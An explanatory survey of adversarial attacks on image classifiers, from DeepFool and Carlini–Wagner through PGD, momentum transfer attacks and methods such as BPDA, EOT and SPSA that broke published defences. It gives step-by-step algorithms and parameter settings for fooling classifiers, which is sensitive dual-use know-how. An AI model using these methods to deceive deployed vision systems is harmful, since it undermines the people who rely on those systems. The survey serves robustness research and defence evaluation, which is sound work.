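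On a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the median ℓ2 perturbation fell from 0.31 with DeepFool to 0.09 with SuperDeepFool, while the average number of gradient computations rose only from 23 to 37. DeepFool's algorithm as written requires a separate gradient for each of the 1,000 classes at every step. These counts are too low to include all those gradients, so the actual amount of computation may be higher.

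On an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network, the line search alone cut DeepFool's median perturbation from 0.19 to 0.16, while SuperDeepFool reached 0.09. On one adversarially trained network, the line search accounted for most of SuperDeepFool's improvement over DeepFool. It cut DeepFool's median from 1.36 to 1.13, compared with 1.04 for SuperDeepFool.

The inventors made these comparisons themselves. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues prove convergence results for the DeepFool step and the projection step separately, under certain conditions, but not for alternating between the two. Their targeted version failed on 1.8% of images, for reasons they could not identify.

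### The Carlini–Wagner attack

Carlini and Wagner went back to the approach of the L-BFGS attack, which minimises a weighted sum of perturbation size and a loss, and reconsidered each part of it. Their ℓ2 attack looks for a small perturbation that makes the model predict a chosen class t:

$$\min_\delta \; \|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot h(x+\delta), \qquad h(x') = \max\left(\max_{k \ne t} f_k(x') - f_t(x'),\; -\kappa\right)$$

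The loss h is the logit difference, the highest logit among the other classes minus the logit of class t. With κ = 0, h falls to zero once the two logits are equal, and from then on only the size of the perturbation affects the objective. A larger κ makes the attack continue until the logit of t is higher by κ, which produces adversarial examples that the model misclassifies with high confidence.

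To keep pixel values between 0 and 1, Carlini and Wagner replaced each one with a function of a new variable v:

$$x_i + \delta_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tanh(v_i) + 1\right)$$

Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, the optimiser can move v freely and the image stays valid. Carlini and Wagner worried that clipping pixels after each step would disrupt optimisers with momentum, which carry part of each step over into the next, but in practice the choice mattered little. With the logit difference as the loss and random target classes on MNIST, clipping after each step gave a mean ℓ2 perturbation of 3.41, slightly smaller than the 3.47 with tanh.

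They minimised the objective with Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each variable. Gradient descent, with or without momentum, found equally good solutions but took longer. The attack can also start from several random points near the original image to avoid getting stuck in a poor local minimum.

The attack has to search for a suitable constant c for each image. The linear example from the first section, with a score of 0.7 and weights of length 2.29, shows why. Let h be the score, cut off at zero. Moving a distance s straight towards the boundary then gives a total of s² + c · max(0.7 − 2.29s, 0). With c = 0.2, this total is smallest at s = 0.23, short of the boundary at 0.306, so the attack fails. The minimum reaches the boundary once c is about 0.267.

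In the linear example, any larger c gives the same answer. On a network, however, a large c makes the first steps move towards the target class regardless of the size of the perturbation, and the search may end at a worse solution. On MNIST, the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1, while with c above 1 it always succeeded but produced larger perturbations. Carlini and Wagner therefore use a binary search to find the smallest c that works.

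### Why they rejected cross-entropy

Carlini and Wagner compared seven loss functions on 1,000 random MNIST cases. The table shows the results for four of them, using the tanh change of variables and random target classes. The mean perturbation size covers only successful attacks.

| Loss | Success rate | Mean ℓ2 perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 100% | 4.35 |
| Difference between probabilities | 44% | 3.22 |
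| Shortfall of the target's probability below one half | 55% | 4.03 |
| Difference between logits | 100% | 3.47 |

Attacks using cross-entropy always succeeded, but their perturbations were 25% larger than those from the logit difference. Carlini and Wagner called cross-entropy the worst of the seven losses, which is hard to reconcile with the success rates of the losses based on probabilities.

Their explanation was that no single c suits the whole search. The gradient of a probability p contains the factor p(1 − p), as with the sigmoid outputs that stalled the 2013 attack on PDF filters. At the original image, the target's probability is close to zero and so is its gradient, so c must be very large to start the search. As the image approaches the target class, the gradient grows rapidly and the same c becomes far too large. For the loss based on how far the target's probability falls below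 one half, the average c was about a million.

This explanation fits the probability losses well. Carlini and Wagner applied it to cross-entropy too, but there the logarithm cancels the factor p, so the derivative of −log p with respect to the target's logit is −(1 − p), which is close to −1 when p is close to zero. A more plausible reason for cross-entropy's weaker results is that the loss keeps falling as confidence grows after the label has changed, whereas the logit difference with κ = 0 stops falling there. The experiment supports their choice of loss better than it supports their explanation.

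### Versions for ℓ0 and ℓ∞

The ℓ0 norm has no useful gradient, so Carlini and Wagner's ℓ0 attack starts by running their ℓ2 attack with every pixel free to change. It multiplies each pixel's change by the gradient of h at that pixel to estimate how much the change helped, then permanently restores the pixel that helped least to its original value. It runs the ℓ2 attack again on the remaining pixels, starting from the previous solution, and repeats the process until the ℓ2 attack fails. Restoring the pixel with the smallest change is simpler, but it produced final perturbations with 1.5 times as many pixels.

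The ℓ∞ norm has a gradient only for the pixel with the largest change. Gradient descent therefore reduces that pixel's change while another pixel's change grows to become the largest, and the two can alternate indefinitely. Carlini and Wagner instead penalise every change above a threshold τ by the amount it exceeds τ. They start with τ = 1, cut it by 10% each time the attack keeps all the changes below it, and stop when the attack can't.

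### How much smaller the perturbations were

On ordinary networks, Carlini and Wagner's ℓ2 attack found much smaller perturbations than DeepFool. DeepFool accepts any wrong class, so for MNIST and CIFAR-10 they ran their attack on every wrong class and kept the result for the easiest one. The mean sizes were 1.36 against DeepFool's 2.11 on MNIST, 0.17 against 0.85 on CIFAR-10, and 0.32 against 0.91 on ImageNet. DeepFool and L-BFGS had found perturbations of nearly the same size on some other networks, and these results make it doubtful that those perturbations were near the minimum, although the difference in networks makes the comparison indirect.

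Carlini and Wagner claimed that their attacks found closer adversarial examples than earlier attacks under every norm, but their own results include an exception. On CIFAR-10, when the attacker could choose the easiest target class, taking repeated small fast gradient sign steps gave a mean ℓ∞ distance of 0.0078, compared with 0.0092 for their attack.

The Carlini–Wagner attack did not always come close to the minimum either. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues measured a median perturbation of 0.21 for it on the ImageNet network where SuperDeepFool reached 0.09.

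### Defensive distillation

The Carlini–Wagner attack became well known for breaking defensive distillation, one of the most promising defences of its time. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, reported that distillation cut an attack's success rate on one network from 95% to less than 0.5%. Papernot and McDaniel (2016), in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*, reported that the defence also worked against the fast gradient sign method.

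The defence trains two networks of the same size. The first learns in the usual way, except that the softmax divides the logits by a constant T, the temperature, before turning them into probabilities. The defender then labels the training images with the first network's probabilities and trains the second network on these labels, again at temperature T. The defender sets the temperature back to 1 when the second network classifies new images.

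During training, the second network learns to compensate for the division by making its logits about T times larger. Carlini and Wagner found that the absolute values of the logits summed to 5.8 on average for an ordinary network and 482 for one distilled at T = 100. Without the division, those large logits enter the softmax directly. For example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 become 200, 100 and 0, and the third class's probability falls from 0.09 to about 10⁻⁸⁷, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The gradients of the probabilities usually round to zero as well, so an attack can't use them to choose how to change the input.

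Papernot and colleagues had observed that distillation shrank these gradients by a factor of 10³⁰ and took this to explain the network's robustness. But multiplying all the logits by 100 changes neither their order nor the decision boundary, so the adversarial examples still existed even though the attacks could no longer find them.

In a short first paper, *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) scaled the logits back down and made two other minor changes to a standard attack. The modified attack succeeded on 96.4% of images, changing 4.7% of the pixels on average. Their new attacks, which use logits directly, succeeded on every image under all three norms, on both MNIST and CIFAR-10.

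Raising the temperature from 1 to 100 had reduced the attack success rate in the original MNIST experiments from 91% to 0.5%. Under the new ℓ2 attack, temperature was almost uncorrelated (−0.05) with the mean perturbation size on MNIST.

Carlini and Wagner concluded that distillation added almost no robustness, though their CIFAR-10 results are slightly more favourable. With random target classes, the mean ℓ2 perturbation rose from 0.33 on the ordinary network to 0.60 on the distilled one. Both figures are upper bounds, so the distilled network may have been somewhat more robust or just harder to attack. Even so, a perturbation of 0.60 typically changes each pixel value by less than three of the 256 levels, so distillation offered little defence.

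Dividing the logits by T before the softmax made the L-BFGS attack work again, but the fast gradient sign method still failed, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why.

They also broke the defence without using its gradients, by making adversarial examples for an ordinary MNIST network and trying them on the distilled one. As they raised κ, more of the examples transferred, and at κ = 40 nearly all of them did. Between two ordinary networks, κ = 20 was enough. *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017) acknowledges that attackers can evade the original defence and proposes a variant. It links that defence to gradient masking, in which a model's gradients become useless to an attacker without the model becoming robust.

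### The cost of the attack

The usual objection to the Carlini–Wagner attack is that it needs a lot of computation. Carlini and Wagner used 200,000 steps per image and target class in their comparison of losses, partly as a precaution, since Adam usually came within 5% of the best solution in the first 1,000 of the 10,000 steps for each c. Even so, they described their ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks as typically 10 to 100 times slower than earlier ones. *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016), which documents a widely available collection of attacks, suggests fixing c to save time, but doing so removes the search that keeps the perturbation small.

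Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues counted about 90,000 gradient computations per image for the Carlini–Wagner attack on a CIFAR-10 network, compared with 25 for SuperDeepFool. On the same hardware, the Carlini–Wagner attack took 735 seconds and SuperDeepFool took 0.48 seconds. The Carlini–Wagner attack may be fast enough for testing a finished model on a few hundred images, but it is too slow for adversarial training.

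More computation does not guarantee success either. On an MNIST network trained to be robust, the same researchers found that the Carlini–Wagner attack succeeded on only 4.63% of images after 90,000 gradient computations per image, while SuperDeepFool succeeded on all of them with an average of 52.

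## From 2016: repeating the gradient step, up to projected gradient descent

From 2016, researchers split the fast gradient sign method's single step into several small ones and recomputed the gradient after each. The resulting attacks were much stronger and showed that several networks that had looked robust were not.

### The basic iterative method

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, wanted to know whether adversarial images still fool a classifier after someone prints and photographs them. Many did. To make the images, they introduced the basic iterative method, which starts at the original image x and repeats

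$$x_{t+1} = \text{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\left(x_t + \alpha \, \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_t, y))\right)$$

Each step moves every pixel value by α and then clips the result. Kurakin and colleagues measured values and budgets in levels from 0 to 255, and their clipping rule for a single value x′ was

$$\min\{255,\; x+\varepsilon,\; \max\{0,\; x-\varepsilon,\; x'\}\}$$

A pixel that starts at 250 can therefore end anywhere between 242 and 255 when ε = 8. They set α to one level and the number of steps to the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, which gives 10 steps for ε = 8 and 20 for ε = 16. This is slightly more than the ε steps a pixel needs to reach its limit.

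On ImageNet, an untargeted attack may only make the model confuse one breed of sled dog with another. Kurakin and colleagues therefore added a targeted version, which lowers the loss for the class to which the model assigns the lowest probability.

The targeted, least-likely-class version was stronger, although its goal is harder. At ε = 16, an Inception v3 network still classified 25.9% of ImageNet images correctly under the untargeted basic iterative method, but only 0.7% under the targeted version. So the untargeted attack missed a successful perturbation within the budget for at least a quarter of the images. Some detail of the set-up may explain this, because Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, later fooled an Inception v3 on all 1,000 of their images with ten untargeted steps at the same ε.

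### Label leaking

In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) trained Inception v3 on adversarial examples made with the one-step fast gradient sign method. The trained network classified 76.6% of clean images correctly, but 88.7% of images that the same attack had perturbed at ε = 8. The attack had therefore turned a wrong answer into a right one on at least 12% of the images.

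They called this label leaking. The fast gradient sign method uses the true label to compute its gradient and changes the image in a simple, predictable way, so a network trained on many such images can learn to infer the label from the perturbation. When Kurakin and colleagues trained and tested with a single step towards the least likely class, which does not use the true label, accuracy under attack fell back below clean accuracy. They advised against testing robustness with one-step attacks that use the true label. Goodfellow's adversarially trained MNIST network also leaked 79 labels in 10,000 at ε = 0.3, too few for anyone to have noticed.

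The explanation is probably incomplete. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports label leaking even when the attack does not use true labels. It also reports that the correlation between gradients turns slightly negative for ε between about one and three levels, which means that a step along the gradient can lower the loss through ordinary overshooting, without any hidden label. Kurakin and colleagues' own results suggest the same problem, since accuracy under the attack that supposedly does not leak rose from 73.5% at ε = 2 to 74.5% at ε = 8.

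Training on one-step attacks produced little robustness to iterative ones. These are the accuracies under attack at ε = 16 for an ordinary network and for one trained on adversarial images made with a single step towards the least likely class. Both networks classified over 77% of clean images correctly.

| Attack | Ordinary network | Trained on one-step examples |
|---|---|---|
| One step towards the least likely class | 29.5% | 73.9% |
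| Basic iterative method | 25.9% | 23.2% |
| Iterative least-likely-class method | 0.7% | 1.5% |

### A random step before the gradient

*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) explained what one-step training had done to this network. A network can achieve a low loss on one-step examples either by becoming robust or by bending its loss surface so that the gradient at each image points in a direction that doesn't fool the network. The training objective does not favour robustness over the bent surface.

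Adversarial training had curved the loss surface of the Inception v3 network. A single step reached on average 19% of the loss that an iterative attack reached on an ordinary Inception v3, but only 7% on the adversarially trained one. The adversarially trained network's gradients had not vanished and were in fact larger, with an average length of 0.17 against 0.10, but they pointed in directions that were unhelpful to the attack.

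The bending was concentrated very close to each image, so Tramèr and colleagues moved away from the image before computing the gradient:

$$x' = x + \alpha\,\text{sign}(z), \qquad x_{\text{adv}} = x' + (\varepsilon - \alpha)\,\text{sign}(\nabla_{x'} L(x', y))$$

Here z is random Gaussian noise and α = ε/2. The attack needs only one gradient and uses half of its perturbation budget on a random direction. The experiments used the version that steps towards the least likely class, with ε = 16/256. On the adversarially trained network, the random start raised the error rate from 26.6% to 64.8%. Two gradient steps without a random start reached only 58.3%, so a random first step worked better than a gradient step on this network. On the ordinary Inception v3, the random start raised the error rate from 69.6% to 80.0%.

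An attacker without access to the network's gradients could also do better than the plain one-step attack. The adversarially trained network had an error rate of 36.3% on one-step examples made on an ordinary Inception v4, compared with 26.6% on those made with its own gradients. Goodfellow's adversarially trained MNIST network had shown the same pattern, with a much smaller gap.

To fix this, Tramèr and colleagues trained on adversarial examples made for other, fixed networks, which the network in training cannot weaken. This improved robustness to transferred examples. In their larger model, an Inception ResNet v2, the worst error rate under such attacks fell from 34.5% to 27.0%. The training did not protect the networks from iterative attacks that used their own gradients.

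### Projected gradient descent

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, combined small steps with a random start. They wrote adversarial training as a problem with two levels:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

The outer minimisation trains the weights θ, and the inner maximisation is the fixed-budget attack. For the inner problem they used projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard method for optimisation under constraints. The name comes from descending the negative of the loss, and the attack itself climbs. It works as follows:

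1. Draw a random perturbation δ from the ball of size ε around the image. Under ℓ∞, this means an independent random change between −ε and ε for each pixel value.
2. Compute the gradient g of the loss at x + δ, and add α sign(g) to δ under ℓ∞ or α g/‖g‖₂ under ℓ2.
3. Project δ back into the ball. Under ℓ∞, cut every change larger than ε back to ε. Under ℓ2, if the length of δ exceeds ε, multiply δ by ε/‖δ‖₂. Then clip the pixel values of x + δ to the range from 0 to 1.
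4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times.
5. Restart from a new random δ as often as the computation allows, and count the model as fooled if any run fools it.

The ℓ∞ ball and the range of valid pixel values are both boxes, so clipping to one and then the other gives the nearest allowed point. Under ℓ2, shrinking the perturbation to fit the ball and then clipping to the pixel range always gives an allowed point, but not necessarily the nearest one.

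This example traces two steps under ℓ∞ for three pixels with values of 100, 252 and 60 on the 0–255 scale, using ε = 8/255 and α = 2/255. The random start and gradient signs are invented.

| Stage | Change to each value (levels) | Pixel values |
|---|---|---|
| Random start | +7, +2, −5 | 107, 254, 55 |
| Step 1, gradient signs +, +, − | +9, +4, −7 | 109, 256, 53 |
| Cut to ±8 | +8, +4, −7 | 108, 256, 53 |
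| Clip to 0–255 | +8, +3, −7 | 108, 255, 53 |
| Step 2, gradient signs +, −, + | +10, +1, −5 | 110, 253, 55 |
| Cut to ±8 | +8, +1, −5 | 108, 253, 55 |

The first value stays at its limit as long as its gradient remains positive. The other two reverse direction in the second step because their gradients have changed sign, which a single-step attack could not detect. For comparison, the change (+9, +4, −7) has an ℓ2 length of 12.1, so projecting it onto an ℓ2 ball of radius 8 would shrink all three components by a third, to about (+6.0, +2.6, −4.6).

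Crossing the allowed range from −8 to +8 takes eight steps of 2. Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of this size to train a CIFAR-10 network and 20 to test it. The network classified 87.3% of clean images correctly, 56.1% under the fast gradient sign method, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under 20. Accuracy was 46.8% under 30 steps with Carlini and Wagner's loss in place of cross-entropy, so the choice of loss made little difference here.

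On MNIST, at ε = 0.3, they also varied the number of runs:

| Attack | Gradient steps per image | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method | 1 | 95.6% |
| PGD, 40 steps, 1 run | 40 | 93.2% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 1 run | 100 | 91.8% |
| PGD, 40 steps, 20 runs | 800 | 90.4% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 20 runs | 2,000 | 89.3% |

Every increase in computation lowered the measured robustness of the same network, and the last row does not show that the decline had ended.

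### What 100,000 restarts can show

The inner problem is non-concave, so PGD may stop at a local maximum far below the highest loss in the ball. To see how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of a few test images from MNIST and CIFAR-10, until the loss stopped rising. For each image, the final losses were tightly clustered, with no outliers, even though the runs reached different maxima, about as far apart as random points in the ball.

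From this they conjectured that no attack that uses only gradients of the loss with respect to the input will find much better maxima than PGD. A network that withstands PGD would then withstand all such attacks, so they called PGD a "universal" first-order adversary. They acknowledged that the experiment does not rule out isolated maxima with a much higher loss.

Random starts could easily miss such maxima. If only one starting point in a million leads to a certain maximum, 100,000 random starts will miss it about 90% of the time. The share could be far smaller than one in a million, because in the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, a box 99% as wide as the ball in every direction fills only about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ of the ball's volume.

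The runs also use gradients from the same model. If those gradients send one run in a poor direction, they can do the same to all of them, and the losses will cluster even though the attack has failed. Clustered losses are therefore better evidence that the search is consistent than that it has succeeded.

Near the decision boundary, a slightly higher loss can be enough to change the label, so small differences in loss between runs can matter. On the MNIST network, going from one run of 40 steps to 20 runs lowered robust accuracy by 2.8 percentage points, because later runs succeeded on some images where the first had failed.

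### Momentum and attacks that transfer

Repeating the gradient step helps an attacker who has the target model's gradients, but it can hurt one who has to make the adversarial examples on a substitute model. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin and colleagues made examples on one copy of Inception v3 and tried them on a second copy trained from different random starting weights. The first copy misclassified 65% of the examples made with the fast gradient sign method, 78% of those made with the basic iterative method, and 100% of those made with the iterative least-likely-class method. Of the examples that fooled the first copy, 56%, 46% and 13% respectively also fooled the second. The researchers suggested that iterative attacks overfit to the network they are run on.

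Dong and colleagues tried to fix this with momentum, which makes each step depend on earlier gradients as well as the current one:

$$g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + \frac{\nabla_x L(x_t, y)}{\|\nabla_x L(x_t, y)\|_1}, \qquad x_{t+1} = x_t + \alpha\,\text{sign}(g_{t+1})$$

Dividing by the ℓ1 norm gives every gradient the same weight. With μ = 1, which transferred best, g is the sum of all the normalised gradients so far. Suppose a pixel's normalised gradient is +0.4 at the first step and −0.1 at the second. The basic iterative method reverses the pixel's direction, but with momentum the sum is still +0.3, so the pixel keeps moving the same way. For an ℓ2 budget, the step is α g/‖g‖₂.

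Dong and colleagues made adversarial examples on Inception v3 with ε = 16 levels and ten iterations, and tested them on other networks. The last column shows results for an Inception v3 that Tramèr and colleagues had trained on adversarial examples from several networks.

| Attack | Inception v3 (source) | Inception v4 | ResNet-152 | Tramèr's Inception v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method | 72.3% | 28.2% | 25.3% | 10.9% |
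| Basic iterative method | 100% | 22.8% | 16.2% | 6.4% |
| With momentum | 100% | 48.8% | 35.6% | 15.2% |

They argued that the basic iterative method gets trapped in small regions that only the source model misclassifies, and that momentum makes the steps steady enough to pass over them. They also offered a simpler explanation, that momentum makes the perturbation larger in ℓ2 within the same ℓ∞ budget. This is plausible because they set α to ε divided by the number of steps, so a pixel can reach its limit only if every step moves it in the same direction, and momentum makes reversals less frequent.

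Attacking several networks at once helped further. Dong and colleagues attacked the average of six networks' logits, then tested the resulting examples on a seventh network, which Tramèr and colleagues had adversarially trained. The attack fooled the seventh network on 40.3% of images with momentum and 18.7% without it. Both versions succeeded more than 99% of the time against the original six. Dong and colleagues won both attack tracks of a 2017 competition with this method.

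Two attacks can be equally strong in the white-box setting but transfer very differently. A white-box attack searches for a perturbation that fools a particular model, and its success rate shows how good the search is. A transfer rate also depends on how similar the source and target models are. If a transferred example fails, the target may still be vulnerable to another perturbation of the same size. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network kept 86.0% accuracy against PGD examples made on an ordinarily trained version of itself, barely below its clean accuracy, but only 50.0% when the same attack used its own gradients. A robustness figure based on transferred examples can therefore be far too high.

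Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, collected more than a hundred transfer attacks and tested them under common settings, with 1,000 ImageNet-style images and ε = 16/255. With ResNet-50 as the source, the basic iterative method fooled the source on 99.6% of images and the fast gradient sign method on only 49.2%. Averaged over the 12 other models and defences, the single-step method did better, fooling them on 28.7% of images compared with 21.7% for the iterative method. Wang and colleagues' own averages are higher for both because they include the source. Adding momentum to the iterative method raised its average over the 12 to 33.1%. They also found that some newer methods do no better than established baselines.

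One of the better methods, variance tuning, adds a correction to the momentum attack that in effect replaces the gradient at the current point with the average gradient over its neighbourhood. It fooled the source model on 99.6% of images, the same rate as the basic iterative method, and the other models on 48.8%. Variance tuning computes several gradients to estimate each average, and Wang and colleagues gave the untargeted attacks equal numbers of iterations rather than equal numbers of queries.

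Tao, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix*, questioned the sign function that all these attacks share. Taking the sign of a gradient is the same as dividing each entry by its own absolute value, so every pixel moves by the full step however weak its gradient is. With a fixed step size, an attack can keep jumping back and forth across a peak without settling on it. Their attack, AdaMI, instead divides the momentum g by a running average of its past size:

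$$v_{t+1} = \beta v_t + (1-\beta)\, g_{t+1}^2, \qquad x_{t+1} = \Pi\left(x_t + \alpha_t \frac{g_{t+1}}{\sqrt{v_{t+1} + \delta_0}}\right)$$

The operations apply to each pixel separately, Π is the projection, and δ₀ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A pixel whose momentum has become small compared with its past values now takes a small step. Tao and colleagues prove that AdaMI converges at the optimal rate on convex problems, where the sign-based momentum attack may not converge. The proof does not cover neural networks, whose losses are neither convex nor concave in the input. Tao and colleagues also report better transfer, but that is weak evidence that AdaMI would be a better white-box test. Auto-PGD, a later white-box attack, adjusts the step size automatically during the run.

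### Catastrophic overfitting

Training on seven-step PGD examples takes eight gradient computations per batch of images, seven for the attack and one to update the weights. One-step training takes two. In 2020, Eric Wong, Leslie Rice and Zico Kolter revived one-step training in *Fast is better than free*. They reported that training with the fast gradient sign method from a random starting point could make a network about as robust to PGD as training on PGD examples.

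They also found that during this training, accuracy under PGD can climb for a while and then drop to almost zero, sometimes within a single pass through the data, while accuracy under the one-step attack stays high. They called this catastrophic overfitting.

*Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* (2020) describes how a large CIFAR-10 network changed during training with the fast gradient sign method. Early in training, the single step raised the loss about as much as PGD did. By the end, PGD raised the loss far more at ε = 8/255, and the loss surface had become sharply curved near the images. In a network trained on PGD examples, the gap between the two attacks stayed small throughout.

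This fits Tramèr and colleagues' account. At first the loss is close to linear, so the single step is a reasonable attack and the network has to become more robust to resist it. Later the network lowers its training loss by making the loss surface more curved instead. The outcome of one-step training also depends on the perturbation budget ε. Mądry and colleagues found that it gave no robustness to PGD at large ε, but that at small ε the loss is often linear enough for the single step to find nearly the same examples as PGD.

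Mądry and colleagues blamed the collapse on label leaking. In their view, one-step attacks produce such a narrow range of perturbations that a network can learn to recognise them. Tramèr and colleagues found that the training also weakened the attack itself, making its perturbations less harmful to other networks, which recognition alone would not explain. An ordinary Inception v3 had an error rate of 36.4% on one-step examples made on the adversarially trained Inception v3, compared with 43.8% on examples made on an ordinary Inception v4, even though the adversarially trained source had the same architecture as the target. Neither explanation accounts for why the collapse is so sudden.

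A random start does not reliably prevent the problem. In 2017, Tramèr and colleagues had already trained an MNIST network on their random-start attack. The network classified more than 90% of images correctly under that attack but only 18.0% under 20 steps of PGD. The random start moves the point where the attack measures the gradient, but the network can learn to make the loss curve there too. The one-step loss does not reveal the collapse, so someone training this way has to run a multi-step attack on held-out images periodically to detect it.

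## From 2017: how attacks were found to fail

Running PGD for many steps reveals when a network has learned to resist only single-step attacks. But by 2018, researchers were publishing defences that seemed to withstand both PGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack. When others examined these defences, they usually found that the model was about as fragile as an undefended one, and the attack had failed to find the adversarial examples that existed.

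### Defences that spoil the gradient

One-step adversarial training can teach a network gradient masking, which makes its gradients useless to an attacker without making it robust. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, studied defences whose design causes masking. They called the effect obfuscated gradients and described three forms:

- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, because the defence contains a step that has no usable derivative or is numerically unstable.
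- Stochastic gradients come from defences that randomise the network or the image, so the gradient for one random draw is a poor guide to the next.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients arise when the defence runs a long loop of computation before it classifies the image. Backpropagating through the loop shrinks or inflates the gradient until it is useless.

Thermometer encoding, for example, shatters gradients. It replaces each pixel value with a row of digits, each 1 if the value exceeds that digit's threshold and 0 otherwise. With ten levels, 0.65 and 0.66 both become 1111110000. A small change to the pixel usually leaves the digits unchanged, so the derivative is zero.

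To attack such defences, Athalye and colleagues introduced backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which runs the real defence on the forward pass and a smooth substitute on the backward pass. For the k-th of l thermometer digits, the substitute is min(max(x − k/l, 0), 1), a ramp that begins to rise at the digit's threshold. Some defences clean up the image before classifying it, for instance with JPEG compression. The cleaned image is close to the original, so the substitute can be the identity function. The resulting gradients are slightly wrong, but the attack still works with more steps. Using the substitute on the forward pass too made the attack many times weaker or ineffective.

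Against randomised defences they used expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages the gradient over n random draws r of the defence:

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_r\left[L_r(x, y)\right] \approx \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla_x L_{r_i}(x, y)$$

Ten random draws of the gradient per step were enough to defeat stochastic activation pruning, which randomly switches off units in each layer. Its inventors had tested it only with single-step attacks.

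If a defence purifies the image with a long loop g, an attacker can use BPDA or search only among images that the loop leaves unchanged. For the second option, the attacker writes x = h(z), where h is differentiable and g(h(z)) = h(z), and optimises z.

Athalye and colleagues tried these techniques on nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. They left out defences with proofs of robustness. Seven of the nine relied on obfuscated gradients. Their attacks defeated six of those seven completely and one partly, within the perturbation budgets that the defences' inventors had chosen. The table covers four of the six.

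| Defence | Dataset | Accuracy its inventors reported | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Input transformations | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend, which purifies images with a generative model | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |

The inventors of random resizing had considered an attack over many random patterns and dismissed it as "computationally impossible".

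The two defences that did not rely on obfuscated gradients both used adversarial training, and Athalye and colleagues could not reduce the robustness claimed for either. Mądry's, one of the two, kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031.

Adding a masking defence to adversarial training could make a network less robust. Thermometer encoding with adversarial training was supposed to reach 80% accuracy at that budget, but BPDA cut this to 30%, well below adversarial training alone. The network had trained on examples from an attack that its own encoding weakened, so it never learned to resist a stronger one.

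### Attacking without gradients

Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, reached similar conclusions at about the same time. They defined a model's obscurity to an attack as the difference between the highest possible loss within the budget and the loss the attack achieves, both averaged over images. Nobody can compute this difference exactly, because the highest loss is unknown, but any stronger attack gives a lower bound. If a defence has 75% accuracy under one attack and 10% under another, at least 65 percentage points of the first figure are due to the first attack's weakness.

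Their stronger attack, SPSA, estimates a gradient from losses alone. It draws n random vectors v whose entries are all +1 or −1, and measures the loss a short distance s away in both directions along each:

$$g = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{L(x + s v_i) - L(x - s v_i)}{2s}\, v_i$$

SPSA can attack defenses that contain non-differentiable steps, and small-scale roughness in the loss matters less because s is not infinitesimal. SPSA reduced PixelDefend's accuracy from 75% to about 10% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, and reduced the accuracy of JPEG compression from 15% to 0% on ImageNet at ε = 2/255.

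Ordinary PGD was enough to break the high-level guided denoiser, a defence that had won a competition and uses a neural network to clean each image before classification. Its original "white-box" test made adversarial examples for the classifier alone and then passed them through the denoiser. When Uesato and colleagues replicated this test, accuracy was 75%. The denoiser is differentiable and its gradients were usable, so they then ran PGD on the denoiser and classifier together, and accuracy fell to 0%.

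Mądry's adversarial training held up again, with 47% accuracy under PGD and 51% under SPSA. PGD failed and SPSA succeeded on only 0.2% of images. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) reports a similar pattern for another adversarially trained model, with 61.1% under PGD and 64.9% under SPSA. This agreement is good evidence that the gradients point in useful directions, but weaker evidence that the models are this robust, because both attacks search locally and could miss the same perturbations.

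The check also takes a lot of compute. The second test used batches of 8,192 for 40 iterations, or at least 327,680 forward passes per image.

### Attacks adapted to each defence

Athalye and colleagues urged researchers to test defences against adaptive attacks, which are designed after the defence is complete and with full knowledge of it. Researchers took the advice, and the share of defence papers that included an adaptive attack rose from almost none in 2017 to about a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020.

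In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented all thirteen defences they had picked from leading conferences, without needing new techniques. Almost all of the defences had passed their inventors' own adaptive tests, but the inventors had often reused an attack that someone else had adapted to an earlier defence.

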